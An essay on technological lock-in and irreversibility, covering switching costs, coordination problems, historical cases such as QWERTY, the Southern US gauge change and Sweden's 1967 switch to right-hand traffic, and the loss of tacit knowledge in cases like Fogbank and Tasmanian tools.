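# Costly reversal and true irreversibility in technological lock-in

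## What it means to say a technological dependence cannot be undone

Technological lock-in occurs when a technology stays in use, whether or not it is the best available, because leaving it is costly or requires many people to switch together. Keyboard layouts and railway gauges are common examples. People often use "irreversible" both for dependences that would be costly to reverse and for those that cannot be reversed at all, though the two have little in common.

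A country that drives on the left can switch to the right, as Sweden did in 1967. It has to move the signs, rebuild junctions, replace the buses whose doors open on the wrong side and get every driver to change over at the same hour. This is expensive, but the cost is finite and engineers know how to do each part of the work. By contrast, a language whose last speaker died before anyone recorded it cannot be fully recovered at any price. Linguists might guess at parts of it from related languages, but the rest existed only in the memory of people who are now dead.

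A reversal restores the earlier technology, skill or institution, or something that serves the same function. Changing which side of the road a country drives on is a costly reversal, because it can be done by known means but takes a large, finite amount of money, time or coordination. A loss is truly irreversible when no available effort can undo it because what restoration would need no longer exists, as when a language dies unrecorded. This difference now matters in practice because offices, hospitals and schools are handing over to artificial intelligence work that people used to do, and some of them may later want it back.

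### Lock-in, switching costs and hysteresis

Users often stay with a technology because of switching costs, the money, effort or lost output required to change to another. Some of these costs are private, such as retraining staff, while others depend on what everybody else does. A driver who
 moves to the other side of the road alone will collide with oncoming traffic. Switching costs tend to grow with use. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) describes a positive feedback in which each adoption makes the leading technology more attractive to the next adopter, through economies of scale, networks and learning. Economists call this path dependence, and it varies in strength.

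Lock-in usually brings hysteresis, or dependence on history, which means that removing the cause of a change does not by itself undo the change. *Irreversible one-hit and reversible sustaining causation* takes up an example that Lieberson gave in 1985. British and American influence helped make English the main language of international communication. If that influence shrank, English would probably stay dominant, at least in the short run, because switching to another language would cost so much. Some systems are also bistable, meaning that either of two states can sustain itself under the same conditions, and history determines which one holds. Driving on the left and driving on the right are two such states. Hysteresis makes a change harder to reverse than it was to make, but a large enough push can still reverse it.

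### Irreversibility as a matter of cost

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher defined an irreversible act as one that would be infinitely costly to reverse, and noted that real cases vary in how costly they are to reverse. They asked whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows what it is worth undeveloped. This led them to what economists now call quasi-option value, the extra value of a choice that people can still change when better information arrives.

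Mielniczuk and Pi (2016), in *Reversal Costs*, use the title term for the cost of undoing a decision and place this cost in the background of all decision-making. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, grades reversibility from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The grade depends on how long the impacts last, how much it costs to revoke the action, and how well something else can substitute for what has been lost.

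Without a scale of reversibility, the word "irreversible" applies to either everything or nothing. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. Yet with enough time, energy and resources, people could in principle undo the effects of any change. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, resolve this problem by treating reversibility as relational, so that whether a change is reversible depends on a particular party's capacities, values and resources. For a farming community whose fertile soil has washed away, the loss is irreversible even though soil forms again over geological time.

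On this view, a national government can sometimes reverse a loss that the community cannot. A loss can also become harder to reverse even though the damage stays the same. After a lasting financial setback, for example, a community may no longer be able to afford a repair it could once have paid for.

A cost scale ranks cases, but it does not show why reversal is expensive. If it is expensive because millions of people must switch at once, a law or a cheap adapter may lower the cost. But if the only copy of a design has burned, no amount of money can recover it. A planner facing a high estimate needs to know which of these situations applies.

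### Cannot be restored, or will not be restored

Medical ethics has worked out one of the necessary distinctions in detail because physicians have to determine when a patient is dead. The neurologist James Bernat separates irreversible from permanent loss of function. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* gives his definitions: a loss is irreversible if no known technology can restore the function, and permanent if the function will not return by itself and physicians have decided not to attempt resuscitation. Permanence therefore depends on what people intend and do, while an irreversible loss cannot be undone whatever anyone intends. Every irreversible loss is also permanent, but someone may still be able to reverse a permanent loss.

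A loss can become permanent minutes before it becomes irreversible. Dalle Ave and Bernat (2017), in *Donation after brain circulation determination of death*, review studies in which resuscitation restored some brain functions after 20 to 30 minutes without blood flow. Organ donation programmes usually wait only 2 to 20 minutes after circulation stops before they declare death, so physicians often declare it when the loss is permanent but not yet irreversible. Critics object that this is too early when surgeons are about to remove organs. Dalle Ave and Bernat answer that five minutes is enough after a planned withdrawal of life support, since in one observational study the longest pause before blood pressure returned unaided was 89 seconds. But they add that nobody may restart circulation to the brain after the declaration, because doing so could invalidate it retroactively.

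Practical irreversibility, the technological counterpart of permanent loss, means that a reversal is possible in principle but nobody has the means, motive or power to carry it out in the time that matters. This is somewhat wider than Bernat's category, since he has in mind physicians who could act and choose not to, while a town or a firm may lack the money. The medical case also shows how one kind of loss turns into the other. Once blood stops flowing and nobody intervenes, brain tissue dies, and a loss that will not be reversed becomes one that cannot be. Similarly, if a closed factory keeps its drawings and its former staff live nearby, reopening it is at first a matter of will, but forty years later it may be impossible.

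A claim that something cannot be undone must also specify a date. Molina Pérez (2022), in *Brain death debates*, distinguishes absolute irreversibility, which no present or future intervention could overcome, from relative irreversibility, which depends on the means available at a given place and time. Most circulatory and respiratory arrests were irreversible in the 19th century, but physicians can now reverse them. Although Bernat describes irreversibility as absolute, his test refers to known technology, which makes it relative. What counts as irreversible may change again. In 2019 researchers restored circulation in pigs' brains four hours after decapitation and found neurons that still responded to electrical stimulation, though Molina Pérez cautions that activity in cells is not the same as a working brain function.

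True irreversibility, as defined above, is relative in the same way, because it refers to available effort. It is still a stronger claim than that nobody today knows how to reverse the dependence. People can later invent a missing method, but they are much less likely to recover the vocabulary of a language that left no trace.

### The same thing, a substitute, or compensation

Whether a reversal has succeeded depends on what counts as getting the thing back. Pols and Romijn give the example of a guest who breaks the host's escargot tongs and buys new ones. The host does not get the old tongs back, but has a pair that grips snails equally well. This is functional replacement, in which a new thing does what the lost one did. Verbruggen includes the choice between identity and function in his measure, since substitutability depends on how much weight people give to each.

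Function is nearly all that matters for tongs, but a community values a sacred grove or an ancestral burial site as a particular place, so planting another grove elsewhere does not bring back the one that was lost. Pols and Romijn apply this point to the European Union's No Net Loss initiative, which permits destroying ecosystems if someone offsets the lost biodiversity by preserving or increasing biodiversity elsewhere. They argue that the offset may leave moral obligations to the people who lived in the destroyed ecosystem unmet, though they do not conclude that such destruction is never justified.

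Compensation is weaker still, because it gives the people harmed something of value without undoing the loss. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel covers both reversal and compensation in a list of conditions for responsible experiments with new technology, which Bergen reproduces. He says that harm should be reversible, and that compensation should take the place of reversal only where reversal is impossible.

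Machines and skills seem to matter mainly for what they do, so a replacement that serves the same function will often be good enough. Whether something counts as a replacement depends on how we describe that function. Suppose a ship's crew has forgotten how to navigate by the stars. A second satellite network replaces the old skill if the skill's function was to find the ship's position, but not if its function was to find the position when satellites fail.

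Irreversible change is not bad in itself. Pols and Romijn cite education as a benefit that is hard to undo. In their view, an irreversible change becomes an irreversible harm when it wrongfully leaves a community worse off than it would otherwise have been. They see the special damage as the poorer set of options the community has from then on.

### Revoking a decision and reversing its effects

A government can close a nuclear power station and still have the waste. Verbruggen discusses the closure in terms of revocability and the remaining waste in terms of reversibility. He measures the revocability of an action by the costs of revoking it, which change over time. Reversibility is the ability to maintain and restore a system's functional performance.

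Bergen turns a similar division into two conditions for a technology to count as reversible. People must be able to stop its further development and deployment, and to undo its undesirable outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic. He derives these conditions from the history of nuclear energy in India, France and the United States. Radioactive waste policy already made a similar-looking distinction between reversibility, the ability to change or take back decisions while building a disposal site, and retrievability, the ability to get the waste out again. Bergen finds both terms too narrow for his purpose because retrievability applies only to waste, and reversibility of decisions about one site leaves out the larger question of whether to give up the technology.

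Stopping the use of a technology and undoing its effects are hard for different reasons. Stopping becomes hard as the technology becomes part of the systems around it. David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. Early on, people can change a technology but know little about its effects, and by the time they know, changing it has become difficult. Large units, long lead times, high capital costs and dependence on extensive infrastructure make the problem worse, and nuclear power has all four. Undoing is hard for physical reasons. Depending on the fuel cycle, nuclear waste needs management for 5,000 to 200,000 years, and closing the reactors does not shorten that period.

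Revoking a decision to adopt a technology does not always undo its effects. A company may be able to cancel a software contract in an afternoon, but the people who used to do the work by hand may have already left. Conversely, another company's payroll system may be so entangled with the rest of its business that nobody dares to switch it off, even though clerks can correct any single mistake it makes.

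### A word that researchers rarely define

Scientists who write about irreversible change mostly do not say which of these things they mean. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues searched three databases and screened 996 articles in full for *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (2025). In 91 of the articles, published between 1997 and 2023, the terms played a substantive part in the argument, rationale or results. Of those 91, 74.7% gave no definition. More than half used the terms as a key analytical criterion or research category, and 27.5% used them to warn against an outcome or signal urgency.

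Existing definitions of irreversibility conflict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fifth assessment report defined a changed state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. Its sixth report instead compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest". A lake that collapses in one year and recovers in thirty is irreversibly changed under the older definition. Under the newer one, the answer depends on the timescale chosen, which would be shorter for a fisherman than for a geologist. Definitions also differ on whether hysteresis counts as irreversibility. One paper calls a change irreversible when restoring the old conditions is not enough and recovery takes a larger push, which describes a costly reversal. A different typology reserves the word for changes from which no shift back is possible.

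Buhr and colleagues distinguish a relative sense of "irreversible," tied to human timescales and concerns, from a categorical sense, in which no reversal is technically or ontologically possible, as with extinction. They also note that calling damage irreversible can mean that the parties involved have judged it too costly to reverse, and that the label can then influence whether anyone intervenes.

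Their percentage describes environmental natural science and should not be used as an estimate for research on technology. The search covered articles in English, left out synonyms such as "irretrievable", and excluded work on combined social and ecological systems. The review also acknowledges that specialists may share a definition they see no need to state. An unstated definition does not help a legislator or an engineer from another field, who has only the word itself.

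### Four questions to ask of any dependence

It is more useful to break the matter into questions that have findable answers.

1. What exactly is gone? It may be a machine, a skill, a body of records or an institution, and the answer has to say whether people want that very thing back or only the work it did.

2. What residual capability remains? This is the skill, records, people or equipment left over from which someone could rebuild a lost capability. Tacit knowledge needs particular attention here. It is know-how that people learn by practice and pass on in person, and because nobody has fully written it down, a complete archive may still lack it.

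3. Who could carry out the reversal? A single user can pay an ordinary switching cost. Other reversals need a whole industry to move together, or a state with the money and the authority to order the change, and the party that suffers from the dependence is often not the one with the power to end it.

4. Could they finish before the harm is done? A hospital that needs three years to retrain its staff can, in the ordinary sense, reverse its dependence on a machine. If the machine fails tonight, the patients on the ward have a few hours.

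## Lock-in held in place by switching costs and coordination

Some lock-ins persist even though a working alternative is still available. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival to the QWERTY typewriter keyboard in 1932, and by the mid-1980s Apple was selling a computer with a switch that changed the layout instantly. Most people kept typing on QWERTY, although owners of that computer needed no new equipment to use the other layout.

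### Three conditions that keep a technology in use

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced QWERTY's lock-in to the 1880s and 1890s. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals with more sensible layouts were coming onto the market. Touch typing, in which typists memorise the positions of the keys, was then introduced as a method for QWERTY keyboards. David thought three features of the typing business then fixed the layout in place.

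One source of lock-in was technical interrelatedness, which means that the parts of a system have to match. An office has little use for a typewriter if it cannot hire anyone who knows the layout, and a layout is not worth learning if few offices own machines that use it.

Increasing returns to common use also helped lock in QWERTY. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more valuable, and each trained typist made the machine a better purchase. David compares this to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour, making that colour more likely on the next draw. In the version he relies on, the advantage of a lead grows without limit, so one colour's share approaches 100%, and the early draws largely decide which colour.

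David attributed QWERTY's lock-in partly to the quasi-irreversibility of investment. A typist who has learned one layout cannot get those hours back and has to spend more hours to learn another. Manufacturers, by contrast, could rearrange the keys cheaply. So they adapted their machines to the typists, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival designs began offering QWERTY as an option. The investment is only quasi-irreversible because a typist can retrain at a cost, but few employers would pay for a skill that the typist could take to another firm.

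Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who has studied railway gauges, points out that quasi-irreversible investment creates switching costs, while interrelatedness and increasing returns create a coordination problem. They make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive to organise. Relearning a lapsed skill is a switching cost, and so is the work of changing from one AI supplier to another. A subsidy can cover one user's switching costs, but it does little for that user if everyone else keeps the old technology.

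Waiting for old equipment to wear out does little to end lock-in. None of the track or rolling stock from the early 19th century is still in use, yet more than half of the world's railways run on the gauge that George Stephenson adopted from a mining tramway near Newcastle. Railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones.

### A hundred users and two standards

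To separate the two kinds of cost, suppose that 100 people use an old standard that gives each of them 0.05 for every user, including themselves, so each gets 5. A new standard gives each person 0.08 per user, but switching to it costs each person 2. If all 100 switch, each gets 8 minus the switching cost of 2, which leaves 6 and is better than 5.

Yet nobody wants to go first. The first person to move receives 0.08, pays 2 and ends up with −1.92. More generally, once *k* others have moved, the next user gets

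0.08(*k* + 1) − 2 by moving, and 0.05(100 − *k*) by staying.

Moving is better only when 0.13*k* is greater than 6.92, so at least 54 others must already have moved. After 53 moves, the next user would get 2.32 by moving and 2.35 by staying. After 54, they would get 2.40 by moving and 2.30 by staying. Each further move makes the new standard more attractive, so the rest follow. The system is therefore bistable, like the choice between driving on the left and on the right.

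A slow changeover would leave all users much worse off around the halfway point, when each would have less than 2.5, about half of what they had at the start, whichever standard they were on.

Varying the switching cost shows how much of the difficulty comes from coordination. If moving were free, a user deciding alone would still wait until 38 others had moved. If moving cost 3.5, even a perfectly organised switch would leave each user with 4.5, which is less than they would get by staying. At any cost below 3, the group would gain by moving together, and the obstacle is that its members decide separately.

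The old standard, the new one and the users are all still there, so someone can solve the problem by setting a date for the switch. If everyone expects the others to move on that day, each user gets 6 by moving and 0.05 by being the only one left behind, so nobody has to be forced. Setting the date may be expensive, because somebody has to bring the users together, settle their objections and convince them that the others will move. The group gains 100 from the switch, so switching is worthwhile only if organising it costs less than that.

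### When a lock-in counts as an error

Economists have argued for decades about how to treat the cost of organising a switch. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) divides path dependence into three degrees and illustrates them with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats.

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. If the two formats were equally good, an arbitrary early lead decided which one people would use for years, but nobody was worse off for it.
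- In second-degree path dependence, people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. This would apply if Betamax had turned out to be superior only after VHS had taken over the market.
- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. A better outcome is or was feasible, someone knows or could have known about it, and people still do not reach it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an error remediable. (Their abstract has "irremediable" at this point, but the definition in the text requires the opposite.)

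In their view, only the avoidable error counts as inefficiency, because it makes no sense to compare the world with an alternative nobody could have reached. They treat the cost of bringing people together as a cost like any other. If organising the 100 users would cost 120, the old standard is the best available to them, however much they might prefer the new one.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that avoidable errors last. The economist W. Brian Arthur had constructed a case in which they would. His first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but after 90 adoptions A yields 19 and B yields 31. If people arrive one at a time and consider only their own immediate payoff, they all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who knew how good B would become could buy the rights to it, sell it below cost to early users and recover the money later. On their account,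 the error persists only if somebody knows enough to see it but nobody manages to profit from correcting it. This is a good reply where a technology has an owner, but Arthur assumed that neither technology had one, as is the case with railway gauges and the side of the road people drive on.

The critics seem to have had the stronger case on the keyboard itself. David had repeated a US Navy finding that Dvorak's layout increased typing speed enough to recover the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In a 1990 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert, who broadly sides with David, reports a higher estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman, but accepts that switching would cost more than it gained.

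David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objected to Liebowitz and Margolis's classification more than to the facts about typing. He uses "lock-in" for a system's entry into a stable state that it can leave only through an outside force or shock. That state may be good, bad or no different from the alternatives. Liebowitz and Margolis, he argues, reserve the serious form of path dependence for situations that everybody would gain by leaving, even after paying the full cost of the move. Rational people would leave such a situation at once, so the scarcity of examples is unsurprising.

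This objection is strong against errors that people could profitably correct today. But Liebowitz and Margolis's definition also covers improvements that were feasible only in the past, and on those the two sides disagree less than they seem to. David wants economists to count errors that were once cheap to avoid but are now too expensive to correct. He complains that economists who ask only whether switching pays now take the cost of switching as given, although a better early decision might have avoided much of it.

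David also accuses his critics of ignoring the economist Oliver Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and those that need public authority. Even if a market fails to organise a switch, a government might succeed. The government's remedy might cost more than it is worth, but David insists that this is different from being infeasible.

### Irremediable does not mean irreversible

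Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether escaping a lock-in is worth the cost, not whether it is possible. Typists could learn Dvorak next month if they wanted to, even if switching isn't worth the cost. Whether it is worth the cost can also change while the technology stays the same, for instance if someone finds a cheaper way to retrain people. David says that a system cannot leave a stable state without outside force, but he does not mean true irreversibility either, since a government or an industry association may be able to supply that force. The lock-in is practically irreversible for one user acting alone, even though the whole group could end it quickly by switching together.

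How hard a lock-in is to reverse can depend heavily on who is allowed to act. Well into the 20th century, for example, British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. According to Puffert, the historian Scott found that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. An earlier study by Van Vleck had defended the small wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from small deliveries.

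The railways could not easily scrap the old wagons because regulations obliged them either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners high compensation. Most of the savings would also have come only after a large proportion of the wagons had gone. The wagons were replaced soon after the state nationalised the railways and the collieries following the Second World War. So the cost of coordination had been high largely because of who owned the wagons and the owners' legal rights. Puffert leans towards calling this a remediable error, though he notes that Scott did not ask whether the change in ownership was worth the cost.

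### The Southern gauge change of 1886

In the early 1880s most American railways outside the South ran on track 4 feet 8½ inches wide, while about 70% of Southern track was 5 feet wide. Where the two gauges met, workers had to hoist each car and swap its wheel assembly, which required yards full of spare wheels. Cars with mismatched wheel assemblies had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

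No railway could fix the break in gauge alone. Gross (2019) explains in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that a line on the edge of the region that converted by itself would only have moved the break to its other end. A line in the interior that did so would have cut itself off from its neighbours. The railways faced the same incentives as the 100 users, with network size measured in miles of track instead of people.

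Most of the Southern mileage, however, belonged to members of a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which the carriers had founded in 1875 to keep up prices. In July 1885 its members agreed to convert the following year, and in early February 1886 they committed themselves to 31 May and 1 June. In the final weeks they prepared the track and took some of their locomotives and cars out of service to refit them. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Over about 36 hours, teams of workers moved one rail 3 inches inwards along 13,000 miles of line. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard for trains to run through. The share of Southern track compatible with the national network rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

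Gross estimates that the cost was at least $1.2 million, or roughly $92 a mile (about $31 million in total in 2019 dollars). He extrapolated this estimate from the accounts of one large railway. A smaller one, the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, spent nearly twice as much per mile, but its total was only about 1.6 times what breaks in gauge had been costing it directly each year.

The cartel gave the companies a place to agree on a date, and by keeping prices up it assured them that they could recover the expense. Gross thinks the change might not have come at that time or on that scale without a cartel or a wave of mergers. But an authority that can end a lock-in may do so on terms that suit itself, and here shippers benefited less than the companies. On the 52 routes Gross studied, freight moved from steamships to railways, but the total volume did not grow measurably up to 1890,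 and the cartel's rates did not fall.

### Sweden moves to the right, 1967

The South was adopting its neighbours' gauge and had no older one of its own to restore, but returning to an older gauge would have met the same obstacles. Sweden was in a similar position, driving on the left while Norway, Finland and the rest of the European mainland drove on the right. A Swedish committee concluded in 1954 that neither side was technically better. The case for changing was the growing number of vehicles crossing the border.

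In a 1955 referendum, 82.9% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left, and 15.5% chose to switch to the right. Parliament nevertheless approved the switch in May 1963 by almost six to one, leaving planners a little over four years to prepare. The government appointed a commission to run the project and paid for nearly all of it through a special tax on vehicles.

Baldwin, an official of the US Bureau of Public Roads, describes the preparations in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. Workers replaced or put up about 220,000 signs and altered some 800 traffic signals. They painted the new road markings in white next to the old yellow ones, and drivers were to follow the yellow until the day of the switch and the white from then on. Bus companies rebuilt about 3,500 buses and bought about 4,000 new ones, though more than half of the new buses replaced ones already due for retirement.

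Planners could convert every part of the system in advance except the drivers. In simulations, people who switched from the left to the right and back made more mistakes than people who had never practised on the right. The planners therefore decided against early training. On Sunday 3 September 1967, traffic stopped for five hours in most of Sweden and for 28 hours in Stockholm, the longest halt. Afterwards, the average driver returned to the left by mistake at least once.

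The change did not cause the surge in road deaths that some had feared. Baldwin reports that fatal accidents in the first two months were well below the usual level for the season. According to Popular Science, 1,077 people died on Swedish roads in 1967, against 1,313 in 1965, and the number later gradually rose again. Sweden had also lowered its speed limits at the time of the switch, and people were probably driving more carefully than usual, so these figures do not show that the right-hand side is safer.

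Sweden remained able to switch to driving on the right, but delay made the switch much more expensive. Baldwin lists estimates of 16 million kronor for a change in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. The government estimated about 400 million in its bill to parliament (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963). The final cost was 628 million, only 5% more than the government had budgeted two years earlier, according to an article on Pocket. Inflation accounts for part of the rise since 1943, and the estimates may not all have covered the same work. But each year also added vehicles, junctions and signs designed for driving on the left.

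### What made a date possible

Both places could copy a system that already worked nearby. The Southern railways connected with a national network on the standard gauge, and Sweden could model its signs, junctions and buses on those of neighbours that drove on the right. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, as cars in right-hand traffic do.

Each also had somebody who could set a date and keep to it. In the South this was a private cartel, so the authority need not be a state. It also doesn't need a popular mandate, at least at the start. Two months after Sweden's change, 57% of Swedes approved of it. Keeping to the date can take resolve. Tredje lagutskottet's *Utlåtande i anledning av väckt motion om uppskov med övergången till högertrafik* (1967), a Swedish parliamentary committee's report, deals with a motion made in the final year before the switch to postpone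 it, on grounds of cost and above all safety. The switch went ahead that September. If enough people had expected a postponement, they would have had good reason to stop preparing.

The people in charge also knew how to do the work. Two major lines between the Midwest and the South had converted their track gauge in 1881 and 1885, and the other railways used them as a template. Canada, Portugal, Argentina and several other countries had already changed the side they drove on, though none had as many vehicles as Sweden, which had two million.

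A country may be able to change a technology and still not do it. Spain's railways have their own gauge, which became more of a burden as the country's economy integrated with the rest of the European Union. Neighboring France uses the standard gauge, engineers know how to convert a line, and the Spanish state could presumably order the conversion. But when Puffert wrote, the estimated cost of $5 billion had kept Spain from converting.

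## Lost knowledge and when it can be recovered

Spain can put off converting its railways because engineers elsewhere regularly lay standard-gauge track and will presumably still know how in fifty years. But a group can forget how to do something it once did well. Reversing the change then takes more than money and an agreed date, because somebody has to relearn the work first.

### How a group forgets

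A group usually begins to lose a skill when its members stop practicing it, for example because a factory ends a product line or a machine takes over the work, as AI software is starting to do in some offices and clinics. The people who had the skill become slower and less confident, but they can still teach it. Later they retire, move away or die. If nobody has learned from them by then, the group has only its records to rely on.

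Records tend to leave out what everyone involved already knew. The instruction to knead dough until it is ready is enough for a baker, but not much use to someone who has never felt dough at that stage. Beginners in a bakery could manage with it because an experienced baker stood next to them and told them when they got it wrong. Without that baker, a learner can follow every written step, produce bad bread and not know which step caused the problem.

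The missing part is tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who say that people may be unable to put such knowledge into words even if they try. A technician who has never written down a valve setting could still do so, but one who judges a mixture by its look may be unable to explain how. Interviewing staff before they retire will preserve the setting, but an organisation needs an apprentice to preserve the judgement.

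### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the ability to make nuclear weapons could be lost, although most people assume that having the physics in textbooks prevents this. They draw on the history of how the weapons developed and spread, and on designers' recollections, to conclude that tacit knowledge is crucial to the work. If design ceased and no new generation learned from the old one, they argue, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense be uninvented, and making them again would be closer to reinventing than to copying.

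An article in The Independent describes how badly the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, misjudged the task. They expected trouble in producing the fissile material but not in turning it into a bomb. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner had advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

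Britain's experience seems to support the same conclusion. British physicists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and did not test one until October 1952, more than five years later. The Manhattan Project took less time. But post-war Britain was also short of money and materials, so missing know-how probably explains only part of the delay.

Uninvention in MacKenzie and Spinardi's qualified sense would make a return to nuclear weapons slow and expensive, but not impossible. The first designers succeeded with nobody to learn from, and their successors would at least know that the weapons can be built. Some advocates of disarmament would welcome even that delay and expense. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the means of "unmaking" a nuclear weapons complex. He treats irreversibility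 as a matter of degree, and as something disarming states should try to maximise.

### Relearning Fogbank

The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a warhead material. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American stockpile, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The main public account is the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit written for Congress.

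The government had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and nearly all the staff with production expertise had since retired or left. The production plant had shut in the 1990s, and only a pilot plant that could make small test quantities remained. A formal model can reduce these remaining records, people and machines to a single parameter for residual capability.

When the refurbishment programme began in 2000, NNSA listed Fogbank among the highest risks and planned to open a new plant early, so that staff would have two years to relearn the process before full production. It also planned to have staff practise in the pilot plant in the meantime and to consider a substitute material as a fallback.

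NNSA carried out little of this as planned. It ran the pilot plant until 2003, moved the money to other weapons and then funded some further work in 2004. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. NNSA had dropped the substitute at the outset, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a proven test record and partly because the agency had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had itself warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

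In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort did not solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was ready a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, of which $22 million went on the production problems, $23 million on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant and its technicians on stand-by. The overrun was between 2 and 3% of what NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost, although GAO complained that NNSA calculated the programme's cost differently from year to year. The overrun also excludes anything the agency had already budgeted for the new plant and for relearning.

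Sources disagree about how much of the delay to blame on lost knowledge. GAO stresses bad management, and notes that the late opening of the plant matches the delay to the warhead almost exactly. A commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects to a newspaper article that took the delay as proof that American expertise was eroding. In answers that the Center also published, the agency describes its difficulties as normal for any new production line, but grants that retirements made them worse. It adds that it has resolved them all and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. These accounts are fairly consistent. The agency needed two years of practice because it had lost the know-how, and bad management left it with only one.

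For another weapon, the B61 bomb, NNSA avoided relearning how to make a material by salvaging it from old bombs. It no longer manufactured the material and had failed to make a satisfactory substitute, but it was dismantling other B61s that contained it. The military had also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds, so there was enough, though salvage works only while the old stock lasts.

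### Measuring how fast an organisation forgets

Nobody measured how quickly the Fogbank know-how was lost. *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), by the economist C. Lanier Benkard, uses better data, from Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Aircraft workers normally need fewer hours to build each plane as the total number built goes up. At Lockheed, the hours per plane fell in the early 1970s but rose when output dropped in the middle of the decade, even though the total was still growing.

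Benkard explained this by modeling experience as a stock that grows with each new plane and shrinks over time. He estimated that about 61% of the stock survives from one year to the next, a loss of about 4% a month. If a factory builds nothing, the share left after *t* years is 0.61 to the power *t*, so half is gone in about 17 months.

| Idle years | Experience left | Extra labour hours per plane on restarting |
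|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 3 | 23% | 61% |
| 5 | 8% | 122% |

The last column is based on the assumption that each doubling of experience cuts the hours by 20%, which is a traditional rule of thumb for aircraft and not Benkard's estimate. By that rule, a factory that has lost over nine-tenths of its experience needs a little more than twice as many hours for its next plane. The extra labor would be expensive, but a manufacturer could afford it.

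Lockheed kept its line running, so figures for five idle years go well beyond what Benkard observed. He also inferred the stock of experience from labour hours and did not test what workers remembered. It is also not obvious why firms forget. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied the American yards that built Liberty ships in the Second World War and found that hiring and firing did not contribute significantly to changes in productivity, although the departure of workers would be the natural explanation for forgetting.

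A curve of this kind also never reaches zero, but a group may lose its last remaining knowledge in a day, when the only expert left dies or somebody clears out a filing room. Benkard's rate helps to estimate how the cost of a restart rises over time, but not when a restart becomes impossible.

### Henrich's model of skill loss

A group can lose a skill even while its members are still practising and teaching it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) reports that the site of Rocky Cape had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen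 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Their copies typically fall short by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are hard to imitate. But they do not all make the same mistakes, and β measures how widely their results vary. A few surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of these. In each generation the average skill changes by

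−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The loss from imperfect copying is −α, and the remainder is the gain from having *N* people among whom to find the best. Skill improves only if the number of learners is larger than

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

Suppose β is 1 and α is 8 for a complex skill and 5 for a simple one. The complex skill then needs at least 1,675 learners and the simple one only 84. If the pool shrinks from 4,000 people to 1,000, the complex skill goes from gaining 0.87 units a generation to losing 0.52. The simple skill still improves, but its gain drops from 3.87 to 2.48. Henrich thinks the archaeology shows this pattern, since Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer during the millennia in which bone tools declined. He roughly estimates the actual pool at 800, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given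 craft.

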